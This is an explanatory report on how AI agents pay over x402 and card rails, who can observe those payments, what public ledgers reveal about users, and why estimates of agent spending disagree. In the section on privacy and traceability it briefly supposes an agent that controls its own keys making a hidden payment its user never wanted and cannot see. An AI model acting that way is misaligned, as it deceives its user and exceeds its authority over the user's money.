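# Financial privacy for AI agents and the traceability of what they do

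## How AI agents pay, and who can see the payment

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal with little or no approval of each step. Some agents now pay for data, computing time and access to other software. The money belongs to the user, the person or organisation the agent acts for. The operator runs the agent and can configure or stop it. The operator may be the user or a company that hosts agents for many customers.

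*How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, an International Monetary Fund staff note (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), describes the change as a move from "click-to-pay" to "decide-to-pay". The user sets an aim and some limits, and the software chooses when to buy, from whom and at what price. Someone may later need to find out what an agent bought and for whom, but the user has ordinary reasons not to make their purchases public. How much these needs conflict depends a good deal on the payment rail, the system that moves the money, because card networks and blockchains create different records, visible to different people.

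### A five-cent data query

Suppose an investor asks an agent to find out who has been trading with a certain blockchain address. Nansen, a company that sells analysis of blockchain data, offers a query for this at five cents, according to its documentation page *x402 Payments*. The buyer needs no account, only a wallet with some USDC in it. USDC, issued by the US company Circle, is a stablecoin, a digital token meant to hold the value of a currency, in this case the dollar.

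The payment goes through x402, a protocol that the crypto exchange Coinbase launched in May 2025. It is named after the web's status code 402, "Payment Required", which had gone almost unused for decades. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced in July that a new x402 Foundation would take over the protocol from Coinbase, with 40 members including Visa, Mastercard, Stripe and Circle.

The agent first sends an ordinary web request without payment. Nansen's server returns status 402 and a machine-readable price. Under *x402 Specification v2*, this response contains the amount, the token, the blockchain, the seller's receiving address and a time limit. It also contains the web address of the item for sale and may include a description. USDC amounts are given in millionths of a dollar, so the price of $0.05 appears as 50,000.

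To pay, an agent needs a wallet, which is software that keeps a long secret number called a private key. The software derives an address from the key. Anyone can send tokens to that address, but only someone with the key can produce the signatures needed to move them out. None of this requires a name. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A402*, a proposed successor to x402, see this as the reason blockchains suit agents, because an agent may have no legal identity to show a bank but can hold a key. A wallet is self-hosted ("unhosted" in US rules) if its holder controls the keys. Alternatively, a company can manage the keys, as in Coinbase's *x402 in the CDP SDK*, a toolkit that spares developers from storing private keys.

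The agent uses the key to sign an authorisation in the format that *ERC-3009* (Kim, Britz and Knott, 2020) proposed for tokens on Ethereum and similar blockchains. It has six fields: the payer's address, the payee's address, the amount, a start time, an expiry time, and a random number that works only once. The signed authorisation is like a cheque made out to one payee for a fixed sum and valid only briefly (65 seconds in the specification's example). Someone else can submit it to the blockchain and pay the network's fee. They cannot change the payee or the amount, because the signature would no longer match, and they cannot use it twice, because the token's program on the blockchain rejects a random number that the payer has already used.

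The agent now repeats its request with the authorisation attached. Nansen could check the signed payment and submit it to the blockchain itself, but it uses a facilitator, a service that does both for x402 payments. On Base, one of the three blockchains that Nansen accepts, the facilitator is Coinbase. It verifies the signature, the payer's balance, the amount and the time window, and does a dry run of the transfer. The seller's server then does the work the agent requested, before any money moves, according to Coinbase's *x402*, the protocol's original code repository. When the work is done, the server asks the facilitator to settle the payment. The facilitator sends the authorisation to the blockchain, the five cents move from one address to the other, and the facilitator waits for confirmation. The server then sends the agent its data and the transaction's identifier. The facilitator never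 holds the money, according to *Facilitator*, part of x402's official documentation.

Li and colleagues object to this order of events because the seller works before it is sure of being paid, and a dishonest seller can take the payment and send nothing. Their concern is fairness, but the problem also affects tracing, since a settled payment doesn't prove that the buyer received anything. An optional x402 extension has the seller sign its offers and receipts, which would give anyone who keeps them some of the missing evidence.

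### What goes on the ledger

Base is a blockchain, a public ledger on which anyone can read the addresses and amounts of transfers. Many computers hold copies, and in practice nobody can delete an entry. The entry for this purchase shows the agent's address, Nansen's address, the amount (0.05 USDC), the time, and the address from which the facilitator submitted the payment. It does not show the query, the user's name, or whether the buyer was an agent. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain-tracing company TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) points out that a scheduled script leaves an identical record, and concludes that most x402 volume does not come from agents.

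An address is a pseudonym, a stable label with no name on it. How much privacy it gives depends on what else people can link to it, and they can link a lot to a seller's address. Anyone can send an x402 seller an unpaid request and get back its receiving address and price. The specification also provides for a public catalogue of paid services that lists both. So unless a seller keeps changing its address, an onlooker can recognise "0.05 USDC to this address" as "one of the more expensive queries at Nansen". Identifying the payer takes more work, but a single slip that links the payer's address to a name also links that name to every earlier payment from the address.

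Coinbase also offers a batch scheme for x402, in which it verifies vouchers off the blockchain and one on-chain transaction can cover thousands of payments. The public then sees their total instead of each payment, but the facilitator still handles each voucher. Coinbase designed the scheme to save on fees, and the added privacy is a by-product.

### A purchase by card

Hodge compares x402 with three other standards. AP2, led by Google, is a framework for verifying that a user authorised what an agent buys. ACP, from OpenAI and Stripe, connects AI assistants to merchants so that a user can buy things inside a conversation. MPP, from Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo, lets machines pay other machines for services such as data feeds and AI model output.

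Suppose a user asks an assistant that uses the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) to buy a $20 kitchen scale by card. The company behind the assistant collects the card details and sends them to a payment company. The request in ACP's *Delegate payment* contains the card number, the merchant, the checkout session, a maximum amount, an expiry time and at least one fraud risk signal. A sample request from the payment company Worldpay also includes the cardholder's name, the security code and a billing address. Adyen's *Agentic Payments integration with ACP checkout flow* (2026) describes the same process at another payment company, where Adyen stores the card and returns a token that stands in for the card number. The agent passes the token to the merchant, and the merchant charges it. The user's bank then approves or refuses the charge, as with a normal card payment.

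Card networks are adding their own systems for agents. Visa issues tokens that are each specific to one agent, and its system also receives the user's purchase instruction. According to PPC Land's trade-press report *Visa builds payment infrastructure for AI agents to shop on your behalf*, before Visa releases the payment credential, it compares what the agent tries to buy with what the user typed. Visa's system therefore holds a record of the user's intent, which the public ledger does not contain.

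Cards are poorly suited to an agent paying five cents for a query. *SoK*, a survey of agent payments on blockchains (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), notes that card networks authorise each payment separately, which is cumbersome when every small step of a task needs its own payment. This is a major reason the cheapest and most frequent purchases are moving to public blockchains, where anyone can see them.

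### Who sees what

| Observer | Data query over x402 | Kitchen scale by card |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seller | Payer's address, the query, the time, the internet address behind the request; no name | The order, a token in place of the card number, delivery details |
| Facilitator, or payment company, card network and bank | Both addresses, the amount, often the web address of the item; no name unless it asks for one | Between them: name, card, merchant, amount, sometimes the user's instruction |
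| Stablecoin issuer | What the public sees, plus the names of its own account holders | No part in it |
| Operator | Whatever the agent logs: task, query, payment, result | The same, and the card details if the operator collects them |
| State | The ledger, plus names and logs that it can demand from firms | Records that it can demand from the bank and the other firms |
| Public | Both addresses, the amount and the time, indefinitely | Nothing |

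Nansen does not ask for a name, but it tracks usage by wallet address. It limits each wallet to 60 requests a minute, and its documentation describes a promotion with half off a wallet's first 100 calls. The address works as a customer number, but it also lets Nansen, which sells blockchain analysis, look up the wallet's transactions with everyone else.

A facilitator serves many sellers, so it can see one payer's purchases across all of them. It often receives the web address of each item too, which makes its records more detailed than the ledger. As a facilitator, Coinbase checks payments against US sanctions lists and risk scores and declines those that fail. x402 itself does not include this screening. Coinbase tells developers that anyone can run a facilitator, and it expects some companies to run private ones with their own identity checks. Sellers can also settle payments directly,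 without a facilitator.

Under Circle's *USDC Terms*, someone who holds USDC but has no Circle account is not a customer, so Circle may not know who the investor or the agent is. It can still block any address from sending or receiving USDC. The terms limit this power to addresses that Circle, at its sole discretion, links to illegal activity. A separate Circle policy allows blocking only when the law requires it or the security of the token itself is threatened. In practice, Circle seems to follow the narrower policy. ICIJ's *Crypto giant Circle rebuffed efforts to help scam victims, police say* reports a complaint from New York prosecutors that Circle would not freeze tokens without a court order, which takes far longer to get than the few seconds needed to move the tokens.

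The agent's operator normally sees the most, since it can log both a purchase and the reason for it. This is no intrusion when users run their own agents, but a hosting company can collect every customer's purchase history and the reasons behind it.

### Where anti-money-laundering duties fall

The state can read the ledger like anyone else, but it depends on firms for the names of the people transacting. Anti-money-laundering law requires intermediaries, the businesses that hold or move other people's money, to identify their customers, keep records and report suspicious activity. Some of these duties apply only above a threshold. The best-known threshold, which the US set in the 1970s, made banks report cash transactions above $10,000.

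A 2001 US law requires financial institutions to obtain, verify and record information that identifies each person who opens an account. Circle's terms require identity checks for anyone who wants to redeem USDC for dollars. Someone who receives USDC from one stranger and spends it with another does not go through those checks.

In the US, whether other firms count as intermediaries depends on control, as Klungness, Rosenthal and colleagues explain in *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?*, a briefing from the law firm Fenwick. A firm that receives money for transmission, or has meaningful control over where it goes, generally needs state licences and has to register with FinCEN, the federal financial-crime agency. A tool that only carries out what the user has authorised is more likely to count as plain technology. A platform that holds wallet keys, pools users' funds, or can pause and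 redirect payments on its own judgement may come under the rules. Klungness and colleagues say it is unclear how the authorities will classify agent platforms. Facilitators seem to be a hard case because they never hold the money and cannot change the payee, but a facilitator that refuses payments based on its own risk checks does exercise some control.

So the payment for the five-cent query, made from a self-hosted wallet, may pass through no firm with a duty to know who is paying. The firms that have names are the exchange that sold the user the USDC and the company that later converts the seller's USDC into dollars. The travel rule, which makes financial firms pass on the names of payer and payee with a transfer, works only if such a firm handles the transfer. Thresholds do not help much either. Hodge observes that agent payments fall below nearly every limit on value and above nearly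 every limit on number, so controls that firms tuned to human customers miss them on both measures.

On this rail, the open ledger partly fills the role that intermediaries play in card payments. An investigator can start from an address, follow the money to a firm that knows a customer's name, and send that firm a legal demand. If a private payment system hides this trail without replacing it, the investigator has neither the trail nor an intermediary to ask.

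### Privacy from whom, traceability by whom

Whether a payment is private or traceable depends on who is observing it, so privacy and traceability are not two ends of a single scale. At least four observers matter separately.

People who argue about "financial privacy" often have different kinds in mind. Privacy from the public keeps a competitor from seeing on a ledger what research the investor's agent is buying. Privacy from counterparties keeps Nansen from connecting the query to the agent's other purchases or seeing the wallet's balance. Privacy from the operator keeps a hosting company from building a file on its customers. Privacy from the state can mean that officials need a court order to look, or that even a court order would get them nothing.

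The effects of traceability also depend on who can trace the payment. If the public can, a journalist can follow an agent's money, but a thief can also find wallets that hold a lot of money. A seller that can trace payments knows whom to contact when an agent abuses its service. An operator needs to compare what the agent spent with what it was supposed to do, or the operator may not notice that something has gone wrong. The state wants attribution, which means linking a payment to the agent, the operator and the user responsible for it.

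A rail can provide some of these and not others, so neither the card payment nor the x402 payment is simply more private. The card payment is hidden from the public but visible to the bank, and through the bank to the state. The x402 payment from a fresh self-hosted wallet is publicly visible, though perhaps nobody can link it to a name.

Privacy and traceability therefore conflict in only two situations. In the first, the payment system cannot show a fact to an observer who needs it without also showing it to others who don't. Public ledgers have this defect, since investigators, competitors and thieves can all read the same entries. A system that hides everything from everyone has the opposite defect, because it also shuts out observers who need the information. Better design could in principle fix both. In the second situation, the observer who needs the fact is the one the user wants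 to keep it from. For example, a state may want to trace the payments of a user who distrusts it, or a hosting company may have to supervise an agent whose purchases the customer would rather hide from the company. No payment technology settles this kind of conflict, because somebody has to decide who gets to look and on what grounds.

Agents also raise a problem that older discussions of financial privacy did not have to address. If an agent controls its own keys and can choose its own payment rail, it could use the user's money to make a hidden payment that the user never wanted and may not be able to see.

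## What an open payment trail reveals about the user

When an agent pays over x402, information about its user leaks in two ways, and preventing one does little to prevent the other. The public ledger permanently records which address paid which, how much and when. The messages sent with each payment go only to the seller and the facilitator, but they may contain the user's name or the subject of a question.

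### Linking payments on the ledger

To learn what an agent is working on, an observer first has to identify which payments it made. Usually this is easy, because they come from the same address. Bitcoin's inventor advised people to use a new address for each transaction. Béres, Seres and colleagues (2020) explain in *Blockchain is Watching You* why people on Ethereum rarely do so. An Ethereum address works like an account. Money left over after a payment stays there, so the next payment comes from the same address. Base works the same way.

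A person's habits can link their separate addresses. Béres and colleagues collected 890 readable names, such as alice.eth, that people had attached to Ethereum addresses and displayed on Twitter. They picked out 129 names with exactly two addresses each and tried to match each address to its partner, using the time of day, the fee the payer chose, and the address's position in the network of transactions. Position helps because two addresses that deal with the same counterparties may well have the same owner. The method produces a ranked list of candidates, not an identification, but a short list is often enough for someone who can check it by other means. Some of the named addresses had also dealt openly with gambling and adult services, which anyone could see without matching addresses.

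These clues work differently for agents. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) points out that the payer in x402 pays no network fee, so the fee clue disappears. The time of day may show when the user assigns work, or only when a scheduled job runs. Counterparties are probably the best clue left, since an agent that does one kind of job keeps buying from the same few sellers.

Deposits into an agent's wallet can also link the agent to its user. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports on research by the blockchain-tracing company Chainalysis into wallets that use x402. In late 2025, the median wallet waited 73 days after its first deposit before it paid anyone. By the third quarter of 2026, the median wait was only 18 minutes. Around 90% of the active wallets that qualified for the analysis received another deposit within 30 days. Each deposit adds an entry to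 the ledger. If the money comes from the user's main wallet, anyone can connect the agent to that wallet and all its other transactions. If it comes from an exchange, the public sees only the exchange, but the exchange knows which customer sent the money.

*AESP* (Wang, 2026) proposes giving an agent a new address for every transaction, as part of a system for keeping agents within limits that their users set. An observer then can't tell from the addresses alone that they have the same owner. Wang concedes that moving leftover money back to the user's vault links the addresses again, and suggests making these transfers in batches, in shuffled order and at irregular times. Funding the addresses creates the same problem, because each one needs money before it can pay anyone. Cryptographic payment systems can hide these links much more thoroughly.

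Once the payments are grouped, an observer can work out what many of them were for, because x402 sellers' addresses and prices are easy to look up. According to FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026), Chainalysis has already sorted agent payments in bulk by type and found that answers from AI models were the largest category, followed by data and search services. It also attributed 88.1% of the payments for model answers to US wallets.

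The best evidence on how much an agent's sequence of counterparties reveals about its user comes from web browsing. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) studies an observer, such as an internet provider, who can see which sites an agent visits and when, but not the pages or the user's request. A research agent visits 70 to 140 sites for one request. The observer runs a similar agent on invented requests and records the sites it visits. A language model then learns from these examples to infer the request behind a new list of sites. By the paper's own measure, the model recovered over 73% of the content of the requests. From several sessions by the same synthetic user, it also inferred up to 19 of 32 personal traits, such as gender or political ideology. The attack still worked with 40% of the sites hidden.

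Someone could do the same with payments, using sellers' addresses in place of websites. The payment trail would have fewer entries, because most sites don't charge. But an internet provider can watch only its own customers, while anybody can read the ledger, even years later with a better model.

### What the seller and the facilitator can read

The agent's payment message can include the item's web address and description. Under *x402 Specification v2*, the seller sends this message to the facilitator twice, once to verify the payment and once to settle it. The data are encoded in base64, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *402 Payment Required*. Base64 does not encrypt text, so the seller and the facilitator can both read the message. Ordinary web encryption protects it only from eavesdroppers.

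*Hardening x402* (Stantchev, 2026) examines what people's software puts into these messages. Some web addresses contain a patient's name, such as /records/john-smith/summary, and others contain email addresses. Stantchev also describes a third piece of text, a "reason" that the agent's software adds, often to identify whoever is asking. Version 2 of the specification has no field for a reason, though it lets the agent's software append information to optional extensions. Stantchev argues that sending such details to settle a payment of a few cents conflicts with the GDPR, the EU data protection law that limits personal data to what a purpose requires. The law also requires a contract with any firm that processes personal data on someone else's behalf, and Stantchev says most x402 deployments have no such contract with the facilitator.

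The facilitator hardly needs the details. None of its payment checks use the item's web address, and the specification makes that part of the payment message optional.

Stantchev's remedy is an open-source filter that wraps around Coinbase's x402 software. After the seller names its price and before the agent signs anything, the filter scans the text with Presidio, a Microsoft tool for detecting personal data. It replaces each name or number it finds with a label for the type of data. If the scan crashes, the filter blocks the payment. The same software enforces spending limits, keeps a tamper-evident log and rejects duplicate payments. Stantchev justifies the duplicate check by saying that x402 has no protection of its own against reuse, but the specification does have one, the random number that works only once.

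No labelled collection of x402 messages existed, so Stantchev generated 2,000 artificial ones from templates in the protocol's documentation and open-source software. They cover seven kinds of use, including AI model answers, data access, medicine and finance. A program inserted six types of personal data into 722 of the messages (36%). The 36% rate is an estimate, so the study cannot show how often real payments contain personal data. The counts are also inconsistent, because each affected message supposedly contains exactly one item of personal data, yet Stantchev scores the filter on 875 items rather than 722.

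Stantchev tried 42 settings. The main comparison is between fixed text patterns and a mode that adds a language-processing model for recognising names.

| | Patterns only | With name recognition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Items found | 62.5% | 83.4% |
| Flagged items that were really personal data | 100% | 97.2% |
| Names found | 0% | 55.1% |
| 99% of scans finished within | 0.02 milliseconds | 5.73 milliseconds |

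Both modes found every email address, card number, bank account number and US social security number. The scan also fits within the 50-millisecond delay Stantchev had allowed for. Nearly all the failures are names. Stantchev's figures imply that the better mode missed 145 items, 144 of them names. The model relies on capital letters and surrounding grammar to recognise names, and "john-smith" in the middle of a web address has neither. Stantchev suggests splitting web addresses at hyphens and dots before the scan, or training a model on this kind of text.

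The test was also fairly easy, because all the text was in English and nobody tried to get data past the filter, as a dishonest seller might by asking for it in coded form.

Better name recognition would still leave some larger gaps. The filter detects identifiers but not sensitive subjects, so a web address ending in /hiv-treatment would pass through unchanged. It also can't hide the web address from the seller, because the agent has already sent its first, unpaid request there by the time the filter runs. It can keep some personal data from the facilitator if the seller doesn't pass on its own copy. The filter has no effect on the ledger, because the signed transfer has no field for the web address or the description, although Stantchev warns of names ending up there permanently.

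### A week of small payments

Suppose a small company in Spain makes heart monitors. Its owner is thinking of selling them in Portugal and asks an agent to look into it. On Monday morning she sends the agent's wallet $20 from the company's main address. By Friday the agent has made 86 payments totaling $5.92.

| Days | Seller | Payments | On the ledger | In the messages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
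| Monday, Tuesday | Medical database | 65 | $0.02 each | Articles on screening for irregular heartbeat |
| Wednesday, Thursday | Law service | 9 | $0.50 each | Portuguese rules on importing medical devices |
| Friday | Travel site | 12 | $0.01 each | Fares to Lisbon, 9 to 12 March |

A stranger who looks up the three sellers' addresses sees two days of medical reading, then legal questions, then travel. The stranger would naturally guess that somebody is ill and considering treatment abroad, or perhaps a lawsuit against a hospital. That guess is wrong, but the stranger couldn't tell, and neither could an insurer or a data broker who bought a list of such guesses. The stranger also sees how much money the company's main address holds, which is enough to make it a target for thieves.

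A competitor can infer more because it starts out knowing more. Suppose it once received a payment from the company and recognises the main address. It follows Monday's $20 to the agent's wallet and guesses from the same three sellers' names that the company is preparing to enter a new market. It can't tell which market unless the law service uses a different price or address for each country. It could test its guess as Jeong and colleagues' observer would, by having its own agent research an expansion and comparing the two trails. It can also keep watching the wallet next week.

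Each seller knows what the agent asked it for. The law service knows about Portugal and medical devices, and the travel site knows the dates. But each can also look up the payer's address on the ledger and see the other purchases. The travel site can tell that its customer has spent the week paying for medical and legal research, has money and probably means to travel. That information is useful for setting a price. If the three sellers share a facilitator, it may receive the web addresses of all 86 items, which would reveal nearly the whole project. Stantchev's filter would change very little, since hardly any of this falls under the six types of personal data.

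### Whose interest financial privacy protects

In 1974 the US Supreme Court upheld a law that made banks keep records of their customers' transactions. Justice William Douglas dissented, arguing that someone who reads a person's checks learns who their doctors, lawyers and political allies are, what their religion is and what they read. The case for financial privacy still rests largely on this argument. People who expect others to draw such conclusions may stop buying lawful things they would rather not explain. Others suffer when the conclusions reach an employer or an abusive former partner. Even wrong conclusions can do harm, as the stranger's guess about the heart-monitor company shows.

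Companies' interest in privacy is narrower and mostly financial. Zhang and colleagues observe that others can infer workflows and decision strategies from the counterparties and timing in open transaction histories. These may be the most valuable assets of a trading firm or a company planning a product.

It is much less clear that the agent has its own interest in financial privacy. It has no illness to hide or employer to fear. If a seller works out its strategy and raises the price, the user pays. Someone could argue that AI systems have interests that deserve privacy, but that would need an argument beyond the usual case for financial privacy. If the privacy belongs to the user, it gives an agent no claim to hide payments from that user.

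An open payment trail is also useful. Zhang and colleagues describe a trade-off in which more privacy leaves less evidence for auditing payments. Agents that have never dealt with each other may need some of that evidence. EthCC's *Privacy for Agents* (2026), the abstract of a conference talk, notes that x402 and ERC-8004, a standard for registering agents on a blockchain, both rely on public records to connect agents. A user who hides everything may find it harder to show a new seller that their agent pays honestly.

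### The argument that payment records deserve little protection

In US law the opposing view goes back to United States v. Miller (1976). Federal agents investigating an untaxed whiskey distillery used subpoenas, without a warrant, to get Mitch Miller's checks, deposit slips and statements from two banks. The Supreme Court held 7–2 that he had no constitutionally protected expectation of privacy in them, because they were the banks' business records and he had voluntarily given the banks the information, taking the risk that they would pass it on. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine. A practical argument for it is that investigators often need payment records to find out whether there was a crime at all, before they have the evidence for a warrant.

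Justice William Brennan replied in dissent that handing records to a bank is hardly voluntary when nobody can take part in economic life without an account. Congress partly agreed, and the Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978 generally requires federal agencies to use formal legal process and notify the customer, though they don't always need a warrant. The Act protects only individuals and partnerships of up to five people, so it wouldn't cover the heart-monitor company.

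The most serious challenge came in Carpenter v. United States (2018). Police had obtained 127 days of a man's location records from phone companies, about 101 location points a day. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that the government generally needs a warrant for such records, even though a third party holds them, because they are so detailed and comprehensive and phones produce them automatically. The majority left Miller in place. Two federal appeals courts then declined to extend Carpenter to cryptocurrency. In United States v. Gratkowski (2020), the Fifth Circuit found no protected privacy interest in Bitcoin's public ledger or in Coinbase's records of a customer's transactions. In 2024, the First Circuit ruled similarly on the tax authority's demand for the records of more than 14,000 Coinbase customers, and the Supreme Court declined to hear that case.

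Even a generous reading of Carpenter would do little to protect an agent's payments on a public ledger, because the police can read the ledger without asking anyone. The facilitator's logs are a better candidate for protection. A list of the articles someone's agent requested looks more like correspondence than like a check, and in 2010 the Sixth Circuit Court of Appeals required a warrant for emails held by a provider. It is also odd to say that a user "voluntarily" disclosed a message that their agent wrote and they never saw. But the seller is a party to the request and can simply hand over its copy.

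All of these cases concern the government. They do not restrict the stranger, the competitor or the travel site, so the constitutional argument does not help a user who is mainly worried about one of them.

### Whether agents make the exposure worse

If the owner had done the research herself, she might have bought a month's access to the database, an hour of a lawyer's time and a plane ticket. Her bank would have seen three charges, but they would not have been public. The agent left 86 public entries with exact times, in an order that follows the work. At this scale, the comparison with Carpenter's 101 points a day is plausible, at least for an agent that works all week.

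The payments may also become more detailed. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that agent payments need richer metadata than consumer payments, because an institution whose agent pays needs evidence of who authorised the purchase, under what budget and policy, and how it fits the accounts. The institution can keep this evidence in its own files, but if developers attach it to the payment message, sellers and facilitators will get it too.

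Most of the damage to privacy comes from paying per request on a public ledger, and a person who bought 65 articles that way would leave the same trail. Agents matter because they make such purchases practical, whereas few people would approve 65 payments of two cents each.

Agents could reduce the exposure in some respects. A hosting company that pays for thousands of customers from one address mixes their purchases together, so the public can't pick out any one customer's, although the company can. This may already be common. On ASPERN's *Agent-rail traffic, day by day*, a site that counts agent payments, 446 addresses account for 87% of the payments it reads. The count doesn't show whether those addresses belong to hosting companies, whose customers would be fairly well hidden from the public, or to individual users, who would each have a very long payment history on display.

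Software can also take precautions that people find tedious, such as changing addresses for each task or making decoy purchases. Jeong and colleagues tested similar defences for web browsing, including decoy requests, and found that they made the attack 29% less effective on average, with little loss in the quality of the agent's work. At two cents an article, decoy purchases would be cheap. But developers have to build these precautions in, and the simplest arrangement for them, a single address that the user tops up from their main wallet, is also about the most revealing.

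## What a payment trail can prove about an agent

Anyone can read a public ledger, but it doesn't record whether an agent made a payment or who that agent worked for. An investigator often has to establish both. Tracing looked easy in the example of the stranger who followed the heart-monitor company's purchases because we assumed that an agent was paying and that it worked for the company.

Several companies and research groups have tried to work out how much agents spend in total, which ought to be easier than tracing one agent. Their estimates are far apart, even though they read much the same public entries.

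### How much of the money comes from agents

For TRM Labs, Hodge started with every payment that known x402 facilitators had settled on the Base, Solana and Polygon blockchains between May 2025 and September 2026. These 198.9 million payments were worth about $52.7 million, an average of 26 cents each. Hodge then filtered out money that probably wasn't ordinary commerce by removing addresses that paid themselves, bulk flows from only one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten different buyers. That left $25.62 million, about half the total.

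Bitquery, a company that sells blockchain data, found that about 98% of sellers on Base took fewer than ten payments in July (*The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month*, 2026). Hodge's screen therefore probably discards most sellers, including honest new ones, though they can't account for much of the money.

Hodge could not pick out the agents from what was left, because an ordinary script leaves the same record. The analysis uses two tests to give a range. The permissive test counts an address as a possible agent if a facilitator submitted its payments, the payments averaged less than a dollar, and the amounts varied. The strict test also requires that the pattern lasted for months and that the address either appears in ERC-8004, the public agent registry, or paid more than one seller. Over 16 months, the permissive test puts the agents' share of the $25.62 million at 7.5%, or about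 $1.9 million, and the strict test puts it at 0.6%, or about $154,000.

Both tests rely on varying prices because they assume that an agent explores different services while a script keeps buying the same thing. Hodge concedes that this may miss agents with a single purpose. An agent that only buys Nansen's five-cent query would count as a script. The price test can also mistake a script for an agent, since a script that sends documents to an AI model may pay a different price for each one, depending on its length. Bitquery found a wallet on Base that had paid one address 13.2 million times in 52 days, at 183,820 different prices. Hodge's screens might have removed it as a bulk flow from a single payer, but the price test alone would have counted it as an agent.

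The strict test also misses agents with short-lived wallets. The heart-monitor company's agent paid three sellers at three different prices, so it would pass the permissive test but fail the strict one, because its wallet was only active for a week. If its owner gave it a new address for every transaction, as Wang suggests, it would fail both, since a single payment can't vary. So the more carefully users protect their privacy, the less likely their agents are to be counted. Registration isn't strong evidence either. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* found that only 3% to 15% of ERC-8004 registrations, depending on the blockchain, led to a valid file with a working service.

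For these reasons I would not read 0.6% and 7.5% as firm limits.

 The true share could be higher if single-purpose agents are common, or lower if many scripts pay varying prices.

### Money that goes round in circles

*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is a more detailed census. It covers the 280 days from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026 and counts 136.7 million x402 settlements on Base, worth $44.1 million. It also includes a rougher count of 49.5 million on Solana, but analyses only Base in detail.

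Ling and colleagues first had to work out who was paying. The facilitator submits each transaction, so the blockchain lists one of the facilitator's addresses as the sender. To find the payer, they took the address that had signed the authorisation and checked that the money had left it. This gave them 491,587 payers. They then grouped addresses that seemed to belong together, either because the same source had funded them, often in identical amounts, or because their endings matched in a way that was unlikely to be chance. A shared source counted only if it funded almost nobody outside the group. This excluded exchanges, which fund wallets for thousands of unrelated people.

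They then used the groups to sort the payments into three classes. A payment is "fictitious" if payer and payee are the same address, or if it belongs to a group that no money leaves. It is "internal" if payer and payee are in the same group but some money leaves it. All other payments are "unattributed".

| Class | Share of payments | Share of value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fictitious | 21.20% | 54.08% |
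| Internal | 63.78% | 16.82% |
| Unattributed | 15.02% | 29.09% |

Nearly all the fictitious payments came from three wallets that paid themselves 27 million times in November 2025 and then stopped within the same two seconds. The largest internal group belongs to a service that advertises itself as lnpay. Its 337 wallets made 31.6 million payments to a central address, which sent 98% of the money back to the wallet that had funded them. The whole exercise used up only $6,917, because facilitators paid the network fees.

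This is not necessarily fraud. A company that hosts agents may well fund all its customers' wallets from one account, and on the ledger this looks much like one operator funding its own fleet. Money that returns to the funder is more suspicious, but Ling and colleagues accept that real customers could be behind some of the internal payments. They claim only that these payments are not between independent parties.

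The upper estimate of independent commerce is therefore over a hundred times the lower one. The lower estimate, $187,861, counts only payments to services in Coinbase's public catalogue from payers with no visible link to them. The upper estimate, $20.26 million, includes all payments that couldn't be proven fictitious. Neither figure separates agents from scripts, so agents' spending could be smaller still.

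Because these payments are so cheap, someone could hide a real payment among millions of meaningless ones for a few thousand dollars. Ling and colleagues could identify the circular traffic because the money came back. Decoy payments to real sellers would be harder to recognise, but the payer would not get the money back.

### Why the totals differ

The count with the most press coverage comes from Chainalysis, which reported in October 2026 that 138.5 million x402 payments had been made on Base by the end of September (Ishtiaque, 2026, *Coinbase’s x402 Records 138.5M Transactions*). Grigera Naón reports that more than 87% of them were for less than ten cents. Visa's *agentic payments from the ground up* gives an earlier total of 109.6 million payments, worth only $15.0 million after adjustments.

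| Count | Coverage | Payments | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hodge | Base, Solana and Polygon, May 2025 to September 2026 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |
| Ling and colleagues | Base, September 2025 to June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
| Chainalysis, in Ishtiaque | Base, up to September 2026 | 138.5 million | – |
| Visa | From May 2025 | 109.6 million | $15.0 million, adjusted |
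| Bitquery | Five blockchains, August 2026 only | 18.3 million | $2.59 billion |

Some of the differences come from the choice of blockchains and dates, but the counting rules matter more. No ledger entry is labelled "x402". The web request that makes a transfer an x402 payment happens off the ledger, and other businesses use the same kind of signed authorisation. Bitquery counted all transfers that used this kind of authorisation, and 88% of the value came from people moving USDC between blockchains through a single program.

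Ling and colleagues show how much the total depends on the counting rule by applying several rules to the same 280 days on Base. USDC transfers from all addresses that had ever submitted a signed authorisation total $42.3 billion. The signed authorisations alone total $772 million. Ling and colleagues use a figure of $44.1 million, which counts only the authorisations that a known facilitator submitted. They identify facilitators from two address lists that other people maintain, so even this basic step needs information from outside the ledger.

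Chainalysis's total is close to Ling and colleagues', but that may be a coincidence. Its count covers three more months and is only 1.8 million higher, while Bitquery found 9.7 million signed transfers on Base in August alone, so Chainalysis probably uses a narrower rule for what to count.

The researchers also disagree about what to remove. For one 30-day period, Levine, a partner at the crypto investor a16z, compares $24 million from x402's own website, about $3 million from blockchain data, and $1.6 million after an analyst filtered out wallets that traded with themselves or passed money in circles, in *The honest number behind AI agent payments*. Chainalysis views wallets that begin by paying themselves more favorably. It calls them "testers", according to Crowdfund Insider's *Chainalysis Shares Insights on Agentic Payments Reaching Key Milestone*, and found that the proportion who went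 on to pay others had risen fourfold in six months. Testing is a plausible explanation when a developer checks new code with one payment, but it can't explain three wallets that paid themselves 27 million times.

Finally, counting payments and adding up the money can give opposite impressions. Bitquery classes 71% of August's payments as agents', mainly because they are tiny and no person approves them, but it says a ledger can't show whether an AI is behind a wallet. Hodge measures money and applies stricter tests, which gives a few percent. Neither figure is much use for estimating how many agents there are.

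### Four questions about one payment

Suppose a week later the heart-monitor company's agent wallet sends $3 to a seller the owner has never heard of. She would want to know whether money moved, which software moved it, who controlled that software, and whether the payment was authorised.

The ledger alone can establish whether money moved, but a transfer doesn't always send money to someone else, as the self-paying wallets show.

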